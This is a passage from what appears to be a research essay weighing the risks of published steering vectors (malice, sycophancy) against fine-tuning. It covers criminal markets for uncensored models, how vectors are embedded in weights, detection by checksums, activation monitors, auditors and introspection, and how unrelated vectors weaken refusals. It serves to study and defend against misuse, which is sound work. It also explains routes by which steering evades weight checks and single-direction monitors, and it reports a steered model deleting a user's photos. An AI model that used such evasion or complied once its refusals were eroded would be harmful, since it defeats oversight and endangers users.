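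However, one malice vector could serve everyone who runs the model it was made for. Deepfake makers need a separate file for every victim, which is partly why there are so many deepfake files. Those files had 14.9 million downloads in total, but only about 430 each on average, while the Kimi vectors get 454 a month. The Kimi figure covers several files, and the two sites may count downloads differently, but the comparison suggests that a useful trait vector could attract users. Very few people can run Kimi K2.6 at home, so a vector for a smaller model might attract more.

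Download counts also don't directly measure marginal risk. The deepfake figures are a good reason to expect people to use a convenient file, but they don't measure how many would otherwise have used a prompt.

### What criminals are known to use

Reports from security companies mostly describe criminals using models that other people built. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes government-linked hackers who told Google's Gemini model to act as a security expert so that it would help them find weaknesses in devices. Other people misusing AI automated account creation to get paid features anonymously. Earlier, in February 2026, Google reported that criminals "struggle to develop custom models". Its investigators found that an underground toolkit advertised as a custom, self-hosted AI ran on commercial products, including Gemini.

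In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho also found that criminals in 2025 preferred to bypass the safeguards of commercial models rather than build their own models. ReliaQuest reviewed dark-web forums and explained that using what already exists is cheaper, faster and more reliable. It also found people switching to open-weight models without safeguards.

BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* estimates that about 70 per cent of the AI products that sellers describe as uncensored are fine-tuned open-weight models, and about 30 per cent are public models with prompts already installed to get round restrictions. Some are free, and others cost between $6 and $990 a month. The Record reports that new versions of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, are adapted from existing models and typically cost €60 to €100 a month.

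These prices are further evidence that ready-made products matter. A customer who pays €60 a month spends far more than the computing bill for Volkov's fine-tune, for something a skilled person could assemble from free parts. Rapid7 likewise describes a market that sells packaging and access more than technical novelty. New sellers keep appearing. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) describes a subscription service that can generate malware, and Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) lists custom models among the goods sold in underground markets.

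Some people who misuse models do train them themselves. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) cites research showing that communities that produce child sexual abuse material retrain models with LoRA, partly to get round restrictions. Lin and colleagues found experienced members of underground forums giving newcomers instructions and scripts for building cheap alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots. That kind of help could also teach people to use a published vector. But Lin and colleagues found only 32 listings related to uncensored models across three forums, so these models may be a small part of what members discuss.

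People often build malicious applications by adding malicious instructions to a model that someone else has altered. 10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications (25 per cent) as explicitly malicious. Its case study of hacking and malware tools found that their makers supplied the malicious behaviour through prompts, connections to other software and the design of the application, without altering the model further. This is some evidence that models without refusals will follow malicious instructions. However, the tools were built to help users attack other people, so they don't show how well an altered model keeps up a cruel or deceitful character towards its own user.

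Having an altered model also doesn't give someone the skill to use it well. When BI.ZONE tested the most popular uncensored models, none could produce a ready-to-use attack tool. In the best scripts, important parts were broken or only partly worked. An experienced criminal could fix them, but a beginner probably could not. A malice vector would not supply that skill, because it changes the model's character and adds no technical knowledge.

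None of the cases in these reports involved a steering vector. That is only limited evidence that criminals have not needed one, because investigators could have missed its use. Google sees its own service most clearly, and outsiders can't add a vector there. Researchers who monitor forums see what people sell or discuss. Flashpoint reports that some criminals now run altered models on private machines, so they don't need to buy access or ask for help in public, and investigators have much less to see. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that one operation may also involve several models, so finding a prompt on one service doesn't rule out other methods elsewhere.

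Lack of demand may be a better explanation, since people writing malware have no use for a hostile or deceitful assistant. People who sell chatbot characters are more likely to want these vectors. Lin and colleagues describe a role-play application with a reported 14,000 active users, many of whom pay $19.99 a month. Such an operator already has the hardware and skill to steer a model, and profits when users become attached to it. A published sycophancy vector might save the operator only a day's work, but its use could affect thousands of people.

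## How easily each change can be undone

Steering and fine-tuning compare differently depending on whether "reversible" means that the person running the model can switch the change off, that a defender can repair an altered model, or that a publisher can take a file back. Steering suits an operator who wants to vary a chatbot's behavior, because the operator's software can change the steering strength between replies. For example, a role-play operator might want a chatbot that flatters some users more than others, or that turns flattering only when a customer tries to cancel.

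### Switching a trait on and off

Steering adds αv to the activations, so setting the strength α to zero restores the original model exactly. Lambert describes an experiment with ten vectors for ordinary personality traits. For nine of them, personality scores changed almost linearly with the strength. He adds that one set of weights could serve many users who want different personalities. The operator would store a strength for each user.

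A LoRA add-on allows much the same. It leaves the original matrix W₀ alone, so software can drop the correction, swap in a different one, or multiply it by a number β:

h = W₀x + βBAx

At β = 0 the model is the original, and at β = 1 it is the fine-tuned one. Values in between apply a weaker correction, though half the correction may not produce half the trait. Add-ons are small, so an operator can keep many of them. Someone who has fine-tuned all the weights needs a full copy of the original model to switch back. The difference in how easily steering and fine-tuning can be undone is therefore one of degree.

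Few misusers need this kind of control. Someone who posts abuse wants the model to be malicious all the time. A fraudster might want it to be warm for weeks and then suddenly apply pressure, but software can also make that switch by changing the system prompt before any reply. A vector does add the finer control over intensity that Banayeeanzade and colleagues found.

A vector may also have less effect if it is switched on late in a conversation. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tested steering for honesty in Llama-3.3-70B while a malicious system prompt pushed the model toward dishonesty. Adding a constant vector to both the prompt and the reply raised the honesty score from 24 to 75 out of 100, but adding it to the reply alone raised the score only to 38. An operator who wanted the full effect partway through a conversation would probably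 have to make the model reprocess the earlier messages with the vector applied.

In the same experiments, constant steering kept the model compassionate over ten turns of conversation, but its replies became less coherent and more repetitive. A fraudster using a malice vector might have the same problem, although nobody tested a harmful trait this way.

### How a vector becomes part of the weights

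Whoever steers a model can also remove the switch before passing the model on. One way uses a bias, a fixed list of numbers that a layer adds to its output. If a layer's matrix W turns an input z into h = Wz, adding a bias of αv gives

h′ = Wz + αv = h + αv

This is the steering formula. For the formality vector (3, −2, 0) at a strength of 0.5, the bias would be (1.5, −1, 0). A model whose layers have no bias would need one added, because a matrix alone cannot do the job: its contribution always depends on the input. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, make this point and study a related edit that does fit into the matrices. It strengthens or weakens whatever the activations already contain along a direction d of length 1:

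h′ = h + a(d·h)d

Here d·h measures how much of the direction d is present in the activations h. If d is (1, 0, 0) and a is 0.5, the activations (2, 2, 5) become (3, 2, 5), while (0, 2, 5) don't change. Glass and colleagues used this edit to make replies shorter. The edit can't create an absent trait, so it may be a poor way to make a well-behaved model malicious.

Another route is distillation, in which someone trains a copy of the model to imitate the steered version. *Persona Vector Distillation in LLM Weights*, a blog post, describes doing this with an "evil" vector. Several of its reported scores, such as 23.456 and 56.789, look like placeholders, so the post is not reliable evidence of how well the method works. A distilled model runs in ordinary software, and people who download it cannot turn down the vector's strength. A vector published for research could therefore reach beginners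 as a finished malicious model. But anyone able to distil a vector could also train a malicious model on examples generated by prompting, so the vector would save only part of the work.

The conversion also runs the other way. *Editing models with task arithmetic* (2023) summarises a fine-tune as a "task vector", the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original)

The strength of a fine-tuned change can be adjusted, as it can with a steering vector. Adding a multiple of τ to the original weights strengthens what the training taught, and subtracting it pushes the model the opposite way. Wang, Zhou and colleagues apply a similar idea to writing style in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*. They take the difference between models trained on contrasting styles and add it to a base model at an adjustable intensity.

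*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under certain conditions, a small change to the activations has nearly the same effect on a layer as a small change to its weights. On ordinary tasks, the paper's trained form of steering came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, with 0.04 per cent as many trained parameters. However, that form adapts to the text the model is processing, so a constant trait vector won't necessarily do as well.

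Adila and colleagues also found that steering and fine-tuning each have limits when used alone. Part of a layer passes on its input x plus a computed quantity F(x). Their steering acts on the sum, whereas fine-tuning that part of the layer changes only F(x). If x is 2 and F(x) is 3, doubling the sum gives 10, but doubling F(x) gives 2 + 6 = 8. Training both kinds of change together beat the better single method by up to 3.8 per cent. A vector might give a misuser who already has a fine-tuned model something that more fine-tuning would not, though these experiments did not involve harmful traits.

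### Repairing an altered model

Defenders can repair only the copies they control, not one on a fraudster's computer. The most likely to attempt a repair are companies that fine-tuned a model for an honest purpose and accidentally made it malicious. If the fine-tuning taught the model nothing worth keeping, the company can go back to the original. Subtracting a trait vector makes sense when the company wants to remove the malice but keep the rest of what the model learned.

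Vetter and colleagues used steering to repair models they had fine-tuned on bad medical, legal and security advice. Subtracting a single feature from the activations of Gemma 2 cut misaligned answers from between 17 and 28 per cent to about 1 per cent in all three fields. They also tried adding back features that the fine-tuning had suppressed. In the Llama model trained on bad medical advice, adding back one feature related to the model's role as an assistant reduced misaligned answers from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent. Neither approach made the models more coherent, and the ones trained on bad security advice were the hardest to repair.

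In Qwen and Gemma 2, the feature that did most to make a well-behaved model malicious failed to repair the fine-tuned models across the three fields. So the researcher can't assume that reversing her malice vector would fix a model that became malicious in some other way.

A defender may not need a vector from the damaged model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* took an honesty vector from the original Llama-3.3-70B and applied it to a copy fine-tuned on risky financial data. The fine-tuning had lowered the honesty score to 46.2 per cent. Steering raised it to between 74.6 and 79.4 per cent, depending on the method, which is well above the original model's score.

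Repair can reduce some of a model's abilities. When the researchers added a constant vector to the ordinary Llama model, its scores fell on tests of knowledge, conversation and following instructions. They therefore developed two methods that correct only the tokens whose activations fall on the dishonest side of a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0 and the target is 4, one method moves a token from −1 to 4 but leaves a token at 2 unchanged. Both methods generally preserved more ability than constant steering, but the method in this example still lost some under honesty steering in Llama, because much ordinary text fell near or below the threshold.

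Steering suppresses the trait only while it is applied, so the trait returns if someone runs the model without it. Removing the trait permanently may be much harder. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports three failed attempts to edit misalignment out of the weights after fine-tuning. In the clearest case, about 97 per cent of the structure that carried the misalignment re-formed within the directions the edit had cleared. Blocking the relevant directions during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, but the model then failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. These results come from one model with 14 billion parameters, so the failures may not occur in other models.

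Further training can undo a change even when nobody intends it to. Glass and colleagues edited the weights of five models so that they stopped refusing harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on general-purpose examples, of which only about 0.1 per cent were refusals. They measured how much of the edit's effect survived, using the refusal rate R at each stage:

share kept = (R_original − R_retrained) / (R_original − R_edited)

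Llama 3.1 8B refused 96 per cent of harmful requests originally, 1 per cent after the edit and 51 per cent after the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning therefore undid (51 − 1) / (96 − 1), or about 53 per cent, of the edit's effect. Across the five models it undid 69 per cent on average, and one model returned fully to its original behaviour. Yet the fine-tuning reversed less than 1 per cent of the edit itself, so the restored refusals apparently relied on a different mechanism.

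A misuser who downloads a model without refusals and trains it for a new purpose could accidentally restore some of them. Defenders can't rely on this, because a different training method with different data removed only 2 per cent of the effect on average. Glass and colleagues also didn't test malicious traits or models that had lost their refusals through fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether an embedded vector or a harmful fine-tune is easier to train away.

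### Taking a file back

If the researcher regrets posting her vector, she can delete the page, and the hosting site can remove the copies it finds. This might deter some casual users, but it doesn't affect copies already downloaded. A vector is no easier to recall than a harmful fine-tune, and because the file is so small, it is even easier to repost than a LoRA add-on or a full model.

Files do lose their usefulness, though at different rates.

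| What someone publishes | Use on a fine-tuned copy of the same model | Use on a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Trait vector | Can work, sometimes with unexpected results | None, unless someone translates it |
| LoRA add-on | May still attach, with uncertain effect | None in its existing form |
| Training examples | Reusable with another training run | Reusable with another training run |
| Prompts and procedure for computing a vector | Reusable | Reusable with a new search for settings, if the model will show the trait |

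The honesty vector still worked on a later fine-tune of Llama-3.3-70B, which suggests that a harmful vector could also keep working after small changes to its model. It may stay useful for as long as people run that model or altered copies of it, which can be years. In August 2026, Vetter et al. and Glass et al. were still experimenting on Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024. A fraudster may not need the newest model, although a more capable one would probably be more convincing.

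Training examples can be reused on different models, whereas a steering vector is tied to one. Vetter and colleagues used the same three sets of bad advice to misalign four models from three families, after which 17 to 35 per cent of answers were misaligned. They also had a language model write new examples based on web documents that strongly activated a harmful feature in Gemma 3. Training Gemma 2 on these examples made up to 10.8 per cent of its answers misaligned, compared with 7.1 per cent for examples based on one of Gemma 2's own features. A harmful dataset can therefore be used to misalign models released later.

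This affects what the researcher should post alongside her vector. Other researchers might want the malicious responses she used to compute it so they can check her work. But those responses could also be used to train later models, long after the vector has become useless.

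## How easily each change can be detected

When a fraudster runs a malicious chatbot on a private computer, other people see only its replies. Nobody else can inspect the weights or activations, so it doesn't matter whether steering is harder to detect than fine-tuning. It can matter when someone else has access to the files or the machine, such as when people share models on a public site, a company runs models for its customers, or one business resells access to a model that another runs.

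### A platform that hosts files

The simplest test for an altered model uses a checksum, a short code computed from the entire contents of a file. Changing even one number in the file changes the code. If a developer publishes the checksum of its weights, anyone with a copy can check whether their copy's checksum matches.

In the toy LoRA example, the correction BA has rows (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 2). Merging the add-on into the model saves W₀ + BA in place of W₀, which changes four of the nine numbers, so the checksum no longer matches. If the operator keeps the add-on in a separate file, W₀ is unchanged and its checksum still matches, although the running model behaves differently. The checksum also still matches under steering, because steering changes the activations and not the weights file.

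| What the operator has done | Does the weights file match the published checksum? | Where the change is |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned all the weights, or merged a LoRA add-on | No | In the weights |
| Written a vector into the weights | No | In the weights |
| Kept a LoRA add-on separate | Yes | In a second file |
| Steered the model while it runs | Yes | In a vector file or the software |
| Added a system prompt | Yes | In the text the model receives |

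Steering is therefore better than merged fine-tuning for getting a malicious chatbot past a check of the weights. But a separate add-on or a system prompt would pass the same check, so a published vector adds little risk here unless the operator has a reason to avoid both. One possible reason is that someone reading the system prompt could see the instructions to be cruel, but couldn't recognize that purpose in a list of 4,096 numbers.

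A checksum mismatch is weak evidence of harm, because compressing a model to run on a home computer or fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose also changes the checksum. The platform still has to find out what the change does. For many altered models, it could do this by reading the description, since their makers advertise that the safeguards have been removed.

A platform could also examine LoRA files directly. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to find add-ons with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The method reduces each add-on to 20 statistics about its matrices and uses a simple classifier to separate harmless add-ons from backdoored ones. It classified every unseen test add-on correctly for three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.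 Because the method never runs the model, checking thousands of uploads would be practical. However, the classifier learned from examples of backdoors, and an add-on that makes a model openly malicious may have quite different statistics.

A vector file contains far less to analyse. A platform could measure its cosine similarity to known harmful vectors for the same model, or apply it to the model and read the replies. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found no signatures or run-time checks in eight steering libraries and vector collections. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) showed that files labelled harmless can have harmful effects.

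### A company that serves models

A company that runs a model for other people can watch its activations, which makes it the observer best placed to catch steering. Its customers can't steer the model unless the company accepts their vectors, but some companies may want to offer that service, and an employee or intruder could tamper with the software. If the company has a vector for malice, it can use the vector as a detector by measuring how far each token's activations h point in that direction:

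s = (v·h) / ‖v‖

Here v·h means multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. For the formality vector (3, −2, 0), the length is √13, or about 3.6. The original activations (2, 2, 5) have a score of (6 − 4) / 3.6, or about 0.55. Steering with a strength of 0.5 changes the activations to (3.5, 1, 5) and the score to about 2.36. The increase is α‖v‖, or about 1.8, and it is the same for every token at that layer, whatever the text is about.

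A rise of 1.8 may be hard to detect in a single token if the score normally varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 2. The average over 100 independent tokens would have a standard deviation of only 2/√100, or 0.2, so the same rise would be nine standard deviations. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so averaging helps less than this, but a monitor that averages over a whole reply could catch steering too weak to detect in any single token.

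The monitor responds to the direction of a change, whatever caused it, so a system prompt or fine-tune that pushes the activations towards malice should also raise the score. The misalignment vectors from different fine-tunes of one model are highly similar, which suggests that a single detector could detect several of these fine-tunes. Steering with (2, 3, 0), however, would not change the formality score, because 3×2 − 2×3 = 0.

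In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) provide the closest evidence on how similar two vectors must be for a detector trained on one to catch the other. They trained models to report being steered, using vectors made by one method, then tested one model on vectors made for the same purpose by other methods. It caught between 64 and 96 per cent of vectors whose cosine similarity to the training kind was about 0.7 or more, but at most 9 per cent of those with a similarity below 0.3. Their detector was the model itself, and an outside monitor might do better or worse, but any detector built on one direction has the same kind of weakness against dissimilar vectors. A company that monitors with the researcher's malice vector would easily catch someone who applied her file but might miss someone who used a different malice vector.

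Training a classifier on the activations can make a monitor more sensitive. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of running models and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell altered runs from unaltered ones. In the two models where he had calibrated the strength of the alterations, the probe was right 95.8 and 75.0 per cent of the time on new cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026), probes were 98 to 100 per cent accurate at distinguishing steering with a pain vector from steering with a sadness vector. Training such a probe requires examples of steered activations, and a company could use a published vector to generate as many as it liked.

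False alarms limit what a company can do with a monitor. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes an earlier monitor that stopped up to 100 per cent of the requests that set off a backdoor, with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent. At such a rate, a service that handles a million harmless requests a day could get almost 10,000 false alarms daily. The rate might be higher for a monitor that looks for malice, because a model also represents malice when it writes a crime novel. A monitor built on a direction like GPT-4o's "toxic persona" feature would probably react to fictional villains.

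### An auditor with the weights

An auditor who has both the suspect model and the original can try to work out the purpose of a fine-tune, for example by subtracting the original weights from the suspect model's. In the toy example, subtracting W₀ from the merged matrix gives BA, and each column of BA is a multiple of (1, 0, 2). This is the direction in which the fine-tune pushes the activations, and the auditor can find it without knowing anything about the training. To interpret the direction, the auditor then works out which words it makes the model more likely to produce.

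Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared activations instead of weights in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through the original and fine-tuned models and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first few tokens. The same subtraction produces a steering vector from a harmful fine-tune. The difference often revealed the subject of the training, even though the text was unrelated to it. In a model trained on risky financial advice, the difference corresponded to words such as "stocks" and "investments", and adding it to the activations made the model mention high returns in replies about other topics.

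The researchers then used a language model to audit 33 fine-tuned models. With these activation results and up to five prompts to each pair of models, it identified the broad aim of the training for 91 per cent of the models. Without the results, it did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. It was worse at details, giving a largely complete description for 30 per cent of the models with the results and 1 per cent without them. For three of the six emergently misaligned models in the set, the activation results reliably revealed the bad training data or odd behaviour without any prompts.

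These fine-tunes were easy to detect partly because each covered a narrow subject. Minder and colleagues found that the broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace, and that more varied training data weakened the traces of narrow fine-tunes. A fine-tune that makes a model manipulative across many kinds of conversation might therefore leave a weaker trace than one that teaches it to give bad financial advice.

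*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such results depend on the training method. The researchers gave 61 small models one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk would show it about equally often. The results of four techniques for reading the models still varied widely with the training method. Mixing the quirk into a model's normal training, which is closer to how unwanted behaviour arises in practice, often made it harder to read than adding it afterwards. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in larger ones, but an auditor can't take the 91 per cent as a general success rate.

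Later techniques have improved on parts of this. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) trains a network to separate what two models share from what only one of them has. It found a feature that controlled the fine-tuned behaviour in all ten test models, while two versions of an older technique did so in four. It found no changes between models whose fine-tuning didn't differ, so it doesn't seem to produce false positives.

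Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several detection techniques on backdoored copies of Qwen3.5-4B. If a model has a hidden habit of talking about whales, for example, a good technique should put "whale" near the top of its list of words. The best technique, which compared weights, put a word for the hidden behaviour in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. A real auditor would have a harder job because, unlike the researchers, they wouldn't know which word to look for. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, and found that two apparent detections reflected the fine-tuning in general rather than a backdoor. When backdoors were designed to evade such comparisons, no single technique detected all of them.

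All these techniques look for differences in trained models, so they can find a merged fine-tune, or a separate LoRA add-on if the auditor has the file. They would not reveal steering or a malicious system prompt to an auditor who receives only the weights, because neither changes the weights. To find steering, the auditor would need to inspect the software and every file it loads, or record activations on the machine that serves the public.

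### People who see only the replies

Someone who talks to a malicious chatbot may notice that it is cruel, but can seldom tell from its replies whether a prompt, a fine-tune or a vector is responsible. The cause may not matter to the victim, but a platform or regulator that receives a complaint needs to know it, because switching off a vector and withdrawing an altered model are different remedies.

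Steering sometimes leaves visible signs. In Lindsey (2026), *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, very strong steering made Anthropic's Claude models fixate on the added concept, lose track of the question or produce garbled text. At more moderate strengths, a model's corrections can be a sign of steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models towards subjects unrelated to the question. When they steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions while it explained probability, it stopped to say it had made a mistake and returned to the mathematics. Llama-3.3-70B successfully corrected itself in 3.8 per cent of steered replies, and four smaller models did so in less than 1 per cent. Without steering, none of 7,892 replies contained such a restart.

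Those figures come from off-topic steering, but a malicious answer can stay on topic, leaving nothing obvious to correct. An operator can also lower the steering strength until the prose reads normally. Sycophancy is harder to notice than cruelty because the user may enjoy the conversation.

Deliberate testing works better than casual use, but it depends on asking the right questions. Szablewski and colleagues fine-tuned models to show quirks only in conversations about cakes, food or the military. When they had a language model study the fine-tuned models' ordinary replies, it found almost none of the quirks. Such a test would immediately catch a chatbot that is always malicious, but it might miss one that turns manipulative only when a customer tries to cancel, unless the tester tried to cancel.

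Business customers can also check a seller's claim to be running a particular public model, using methods that several projects are developing. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes that a provider can save money by secretly substituting a smaller model, a compressed copy or a cheaper system prompt, and that customers can't detect occasional substitutions from the text alone. *DiFR* (2025) has the customer replay the provider's output on a trusted copy of the model. When both run the same model, more than 98 per cent of the tokens match exactly. With about 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly. *TOPLOC* (2025) has the provider keep a compact record of the activations for someone else to compare with a fresh run on the same input. It detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in its experiments.

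Steering changes both a model's activations and the tokens it produces, so in principle a check on either could detect it. The same checks could also detect a fine-tune or a hidden prompt. The published figures do not measure how well the checks would detect a weak vector. The checks also need a reference to compare against. A business that sells a chatbot as its own custom character has never claimed that it behaves like the original model, and a match to the seller's declared settings would show only that the declaration was true.

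### The model itself

A model that could detect steering could warn the user or refuse to continue, without an outside monitor. Lindsey tested this by telling Claude models that someone might inject "thoughts" into their activations and asking whether they noticed anything. Each injection added a vector for a word such as "dust" or "poetry". At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. It usually missed weak injections. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injection. A user who knows nothing about steering would presumably get even less warning.

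Other researchers have found that detection depends heavily on how the model is prompted. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model that first read a document explaining how it might detect an injection did so in 39.9 per cent of cases, with false alarms in 0.8 per cent. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports substantial detection by a Qwen and a Llama model, with no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials, but the models often named the wrong concept, which suggests they noticed something odd without being able to identify it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asks whether even successful detection is more than sensitivity to irregularity. Such sensitivity would be enough for a company that only wanted an alarm, but the company would learn little about whether the vector was for malice or for plain prose.

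Ferrara obtained much worse results than Lindsey with open-weight models. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, he altered the activations of eight models with between 0.5 billion and 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. He measured the probability that a model's report rates a randomly chosen altered run as more suspicious than an unaltered one, so guessing scores 0.5. The eight models scored about 0.5007. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same answer but expressed less confidence in it after an alteration, and using that confidence to tell the runs apart scored 0.647. The difference from Lindsey's result may be due to the models or the wording of the question. Ferrara's models were probably much smaller, and his experiments included unaltered runs, so a model could not score well by always saying yes.

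His experiments with the pain vector are more relevant to harmful steering because it changed the model's choices. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials under the pain vector, compared with 16 to 29 per cent under a sadness vector. In the main tests of self-report, it never named the injected pain in 2,880 steered trials. A separate, unsteered model could often identify the injected emotion by reading the steered replies. Checking a chatbot's output with a second model may therefore be more useful than asking the chatbot about itself.

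Training can make models much better at detecting that they are being steered. Before training, the seven open-weight models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa studied detected steering in 0 to 8 per cent of trials. After training, they detected it in 43 to 95.5 per cent of trials with concepts that had not appeared in the training, and they raised no false alarms.

| Set-up | Steered trials noticed | False alarms |
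|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, told that injections were possible (Lindsey) | About 20 per cent, with the concept named correctly | 0 in 100 trials |
| A model given an explanatory document (*Latent Introspection*) | 39.9 per cent | 0.8 per cent |
| Seven models trained to notice steering (Fonseca Rivera and Africa) | 43 to 95.5 per cent | None |

The training cut Gemma 2 9B's score on a test of school mathematics from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent, although a weaker version of the same add-on still let the model detect steering and recovered part of the loss. Detecting the steering also didn't help the models resist it. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers, the trained versions gave those answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. One reason is that strong steering made the untrained models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent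 and gave the wrong answer clearly.

A simple instruction can make at least one model more resistant to steering. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, successful corrections rose from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent of steered replies. A company could put such an instruction in its system prompt at no cost. But most steered replies still contained no successful correction, and anyone with enough control of the machine to add a vector can usually delete the instruction too.

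## Where the comparison with fine-tuning does not settle the matter

The argument that misusers could fine-tune a model anyway does not cover people who use a published vector without meaning harm, lack the model's weights or cannot retrain them. A company could download a vector for an innocent purpose and accidentally weaken its chatbot's refusals. A developer could release a model that resists fine-tuning, or sell access that allows steering but not training. If a vector made for an open-weight model also worked in a closed one, it might affect a model that outsiders cannot freely retrain.

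### Losing refusals by accident

Steering can weaken a model's refusals even when the vector is unrelated to refusal. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered open-weight models in random directions and gave them the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test. On average across 1,000 directions, Llama 3 8B complied with 17 per cent of the requests and Qwen 2.5 7B with 10 per cent. A second model judged the replies and counted nonsense as safe, so garbled text did not inflate these figures.

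When Llama 3.1 8B was steered with 1,000 sparse autoencoder features, one at a time, it complied with harmful requests 11 per cent of the time. Of those features, 668 overcame the model's refusal of at least five requests. The most effective one, which concerns corporate branding, did so for 49. No feature worked on every request, and a feature that worked on one often failed on others of the same kind. A company that tested its steered chatbot on a handful of harmful requests could easily miss the ones it would now answer.

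In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied two vectors that a company might want to use. One makes a model more likely to answer requests, so that it refuses fewer harmless ones. The other makes it reply in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Both worked as intended, and in Gemma 7B, for example, the first cut refusals of harmless requests from 18 to 1 per cent, while the second raised the share of valid JSON from 69 to 81 per cent.

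Both vectors also made the models less safe. The willingness vector raised Llama 3 8B's compliance with the harmful requests in HarmBench from 2 to 38.5 per cent, which is perhaps to be expected from a vector meant to reduce refusals. The JSON vector is more worrying because it concerns only the format of the reply, yet it raised Llama 2 7B's compliance from zero to 11.5 per cent.

Steering also made the models easier to trick. An automated method for rewording harmful requests succeeded 77 per cent of the time on the ordinary Llama 2 7B, 95 per cent with the willingness vector and about 89 per cent with the JSON vector. Two other methods worked better on the steered model, but Xiong and colleagues tried these on only 50 requests. With one of them, the JSON vector raised successes from 5 to 7, which could easily be chance.

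The vectors in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) are closer to the researcher's. They include vectors for sycophancy, openness and a tendency to make things up, in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the vector and the model, steering raised the success rate of harmful requests by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The biggest changes appeared when the requests came with simple trick prompts. Without those, the change was usually under 15 points. Steering towards sycophancy generally made the models less safe, perhaps because a model steered to please users is also more likely to comply with harmful requests.

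None of these three studies reports results for a malice vector, but they give good reason to expect that a novelist who steers a model towards cruelty to write a villain's dialogue, or a company that steers its assistant to be more flattering, will unintentionally weaken some refusals. The novelist's private copy may never receive a harmful request, but the company's chatbot may receive many. The people who send them can benefit from the weakened refusals without having the vector or knowing that the company uses one.

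### Why it happens, and a partial cure

Xiong and colleagues suggest a simple picture. Suppose a model refuses when its activations h point far enough in a particular direction r. Steering then changes the score that decides the matter:

r·h′ = r·h + α(r·v)

If the vector v points partly away from r, adding it lowers the score. In the formality example, let r be (0, 1, 0), and suppose the model refuses whenever the score is at least 1.5. A harmful request produces the activations (2, 2, 5), so the score is 2 and the model refuses. Steering with the formality vector (3, −2, 0) at a strength of 0.5 changes the activations to (3.5, 1, 5). The score drops to 1, so the model answers the harmful request in a formal tone.

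Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the models' choice of words mainly in the first few tokens, where a refusal would normally begin. This early part of a reply seems to matter most because a model that has started to answer tends to continue.

Li and colleagues tested the geometric explanation by measuring the cosine similarity between each vector and the model's refusal direction. In five of their six models, under one kind of trick prompt, this similarity accounted for at least 85 per cent of the variation in how much the vectors changed the success rate, but in the smallest model it accounted for almost none.

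Overlap with a refusal direction cannot fully explain why steering weakens refusals. Korznikov and colleagues weakened refusals with random directions, and in a model with 4,096 activations per layer, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 (1/√4,096) with any given direction. Their steering was strong, so general disruption of the model may also play a part.

If the overlap with r causes the damage, an obvious remedy is to remove it from the vector. When r has length 1, the corrected vector is

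v* = v − (r·v)r

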